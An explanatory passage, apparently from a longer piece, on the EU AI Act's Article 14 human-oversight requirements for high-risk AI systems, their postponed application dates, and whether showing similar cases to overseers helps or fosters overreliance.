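The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for AI systems that it classifies as high-risk. Article 14, as adopted in 2024, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable its overseers to:

- understand its capacities and limitations well enough to monitor it and notice anomalies;
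- remain aware that they may rely on its output too readily;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or override its output;
- intervene or stop it safely.

These requirements don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I. The National Law Review gives employment and credit assessment as examples of the first group and medical devices as an example of the second, so the earlier date probably applies to the loan models and the later one to the X-ray network.

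Systems already on the market before the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. So a private clinic could keep using an older X-ray network without Article 14 ever applying to it.

Article 14 doesn't prescribe any particular kind of explanation. Showing similar cases could help overseers interpret outputs and learn a system's limitations, especially if the display includes true labels and cases that received other outputs. The provider must separately give overseers the power to override or stop the system. Similar cases could also work against the aim of limiting overreliance, since people who saw two similar cases without labels moved towards a bird classifier's suggestions whether these were right or wrong.

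A provider that only added three matching X-rays to the screen would therefore have little evidence that oversight was effective. It would have a stronger case if it had tested whether overseers rejected wrong outputs, accepted correct ones and noticed a planted flaw. The European Commission has to issue guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15, and these guidelines could clarify whether providers need such evidence.
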